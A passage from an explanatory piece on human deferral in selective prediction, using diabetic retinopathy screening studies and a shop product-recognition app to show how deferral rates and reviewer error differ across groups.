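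Some groups send more degraded images than others, so the rule defers more of their images. Suppose 5% of one clinic's images are dark and 40% of another's. With the coverages used above, the rule defers 12.5% of the first clinic's images and 30% of the second's. If reviewers are wrong on 25% of the dark images, the system error is 3.0% at the first clinic and 7.7% at the second, even though the selective risk is 2% at both.

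In eye screening, older patients and those with other eye diseases may wait longest. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a 2019 study with a hand-held camera, one grader could not grade 29.4% of the images taken without pupil-widening drops. Of these, 69.2% came from eyes with a clouded lens. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, a study at an eye hospital, found retinal detachment in 10.0% of patients whose images gave no usable reference measurement and in 1.2% of the others.

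Deferral can benefit such patients. In the hand-held camera study, 37 of the eyes turned out to need urgent cataract surgery. A system that doesn't defer poor images can leave these patients falsely reassured. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested screening software at ten Danish general practices. Human quality controllers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable, but the software flagged none. Patients with ungradable images had a mean age of 62.7, compared with 59.3 for all patients.

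The accuracy analysis included 62 of the ungradable images. The published counts show that the software reported no retinopathy in 58 of them and missed two of the four that had it. The software looks for red spots, which blur can hide, so it may report no retinopathy by default when an image is blurred. Leaving out the ungradable images raised the share of retinopathy it found from 73.7% to 80.0%, but only those four diseased images account for the difference.

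Some studies leave such patients out of their results. Both *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, and *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* excluded images that people could not grade.

### Reviewers in the shop example

The shop's test plan already has two employees each name the products in 25 images from every degraded condition. If the rule defers 60% of the images in one condition, about 30 of the 50 readings count towards the estimate of the reviewers' error. With 3 wrong readings out of 30, the observed error is 10%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 24%, so the builder should give the employees more of the deferred images before relying on the observed error.

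Once the app is in use, the cashier's scan can show whether the employee named the right product. The builder can then compare employees' errors on dark and clear photographs, and early and late in a shift. Grouping deferrals by store and phone model would show whether some customers wait much more often than others. If most of the delays come from one badly lit store, better lighting there may help more than changing the threshold.
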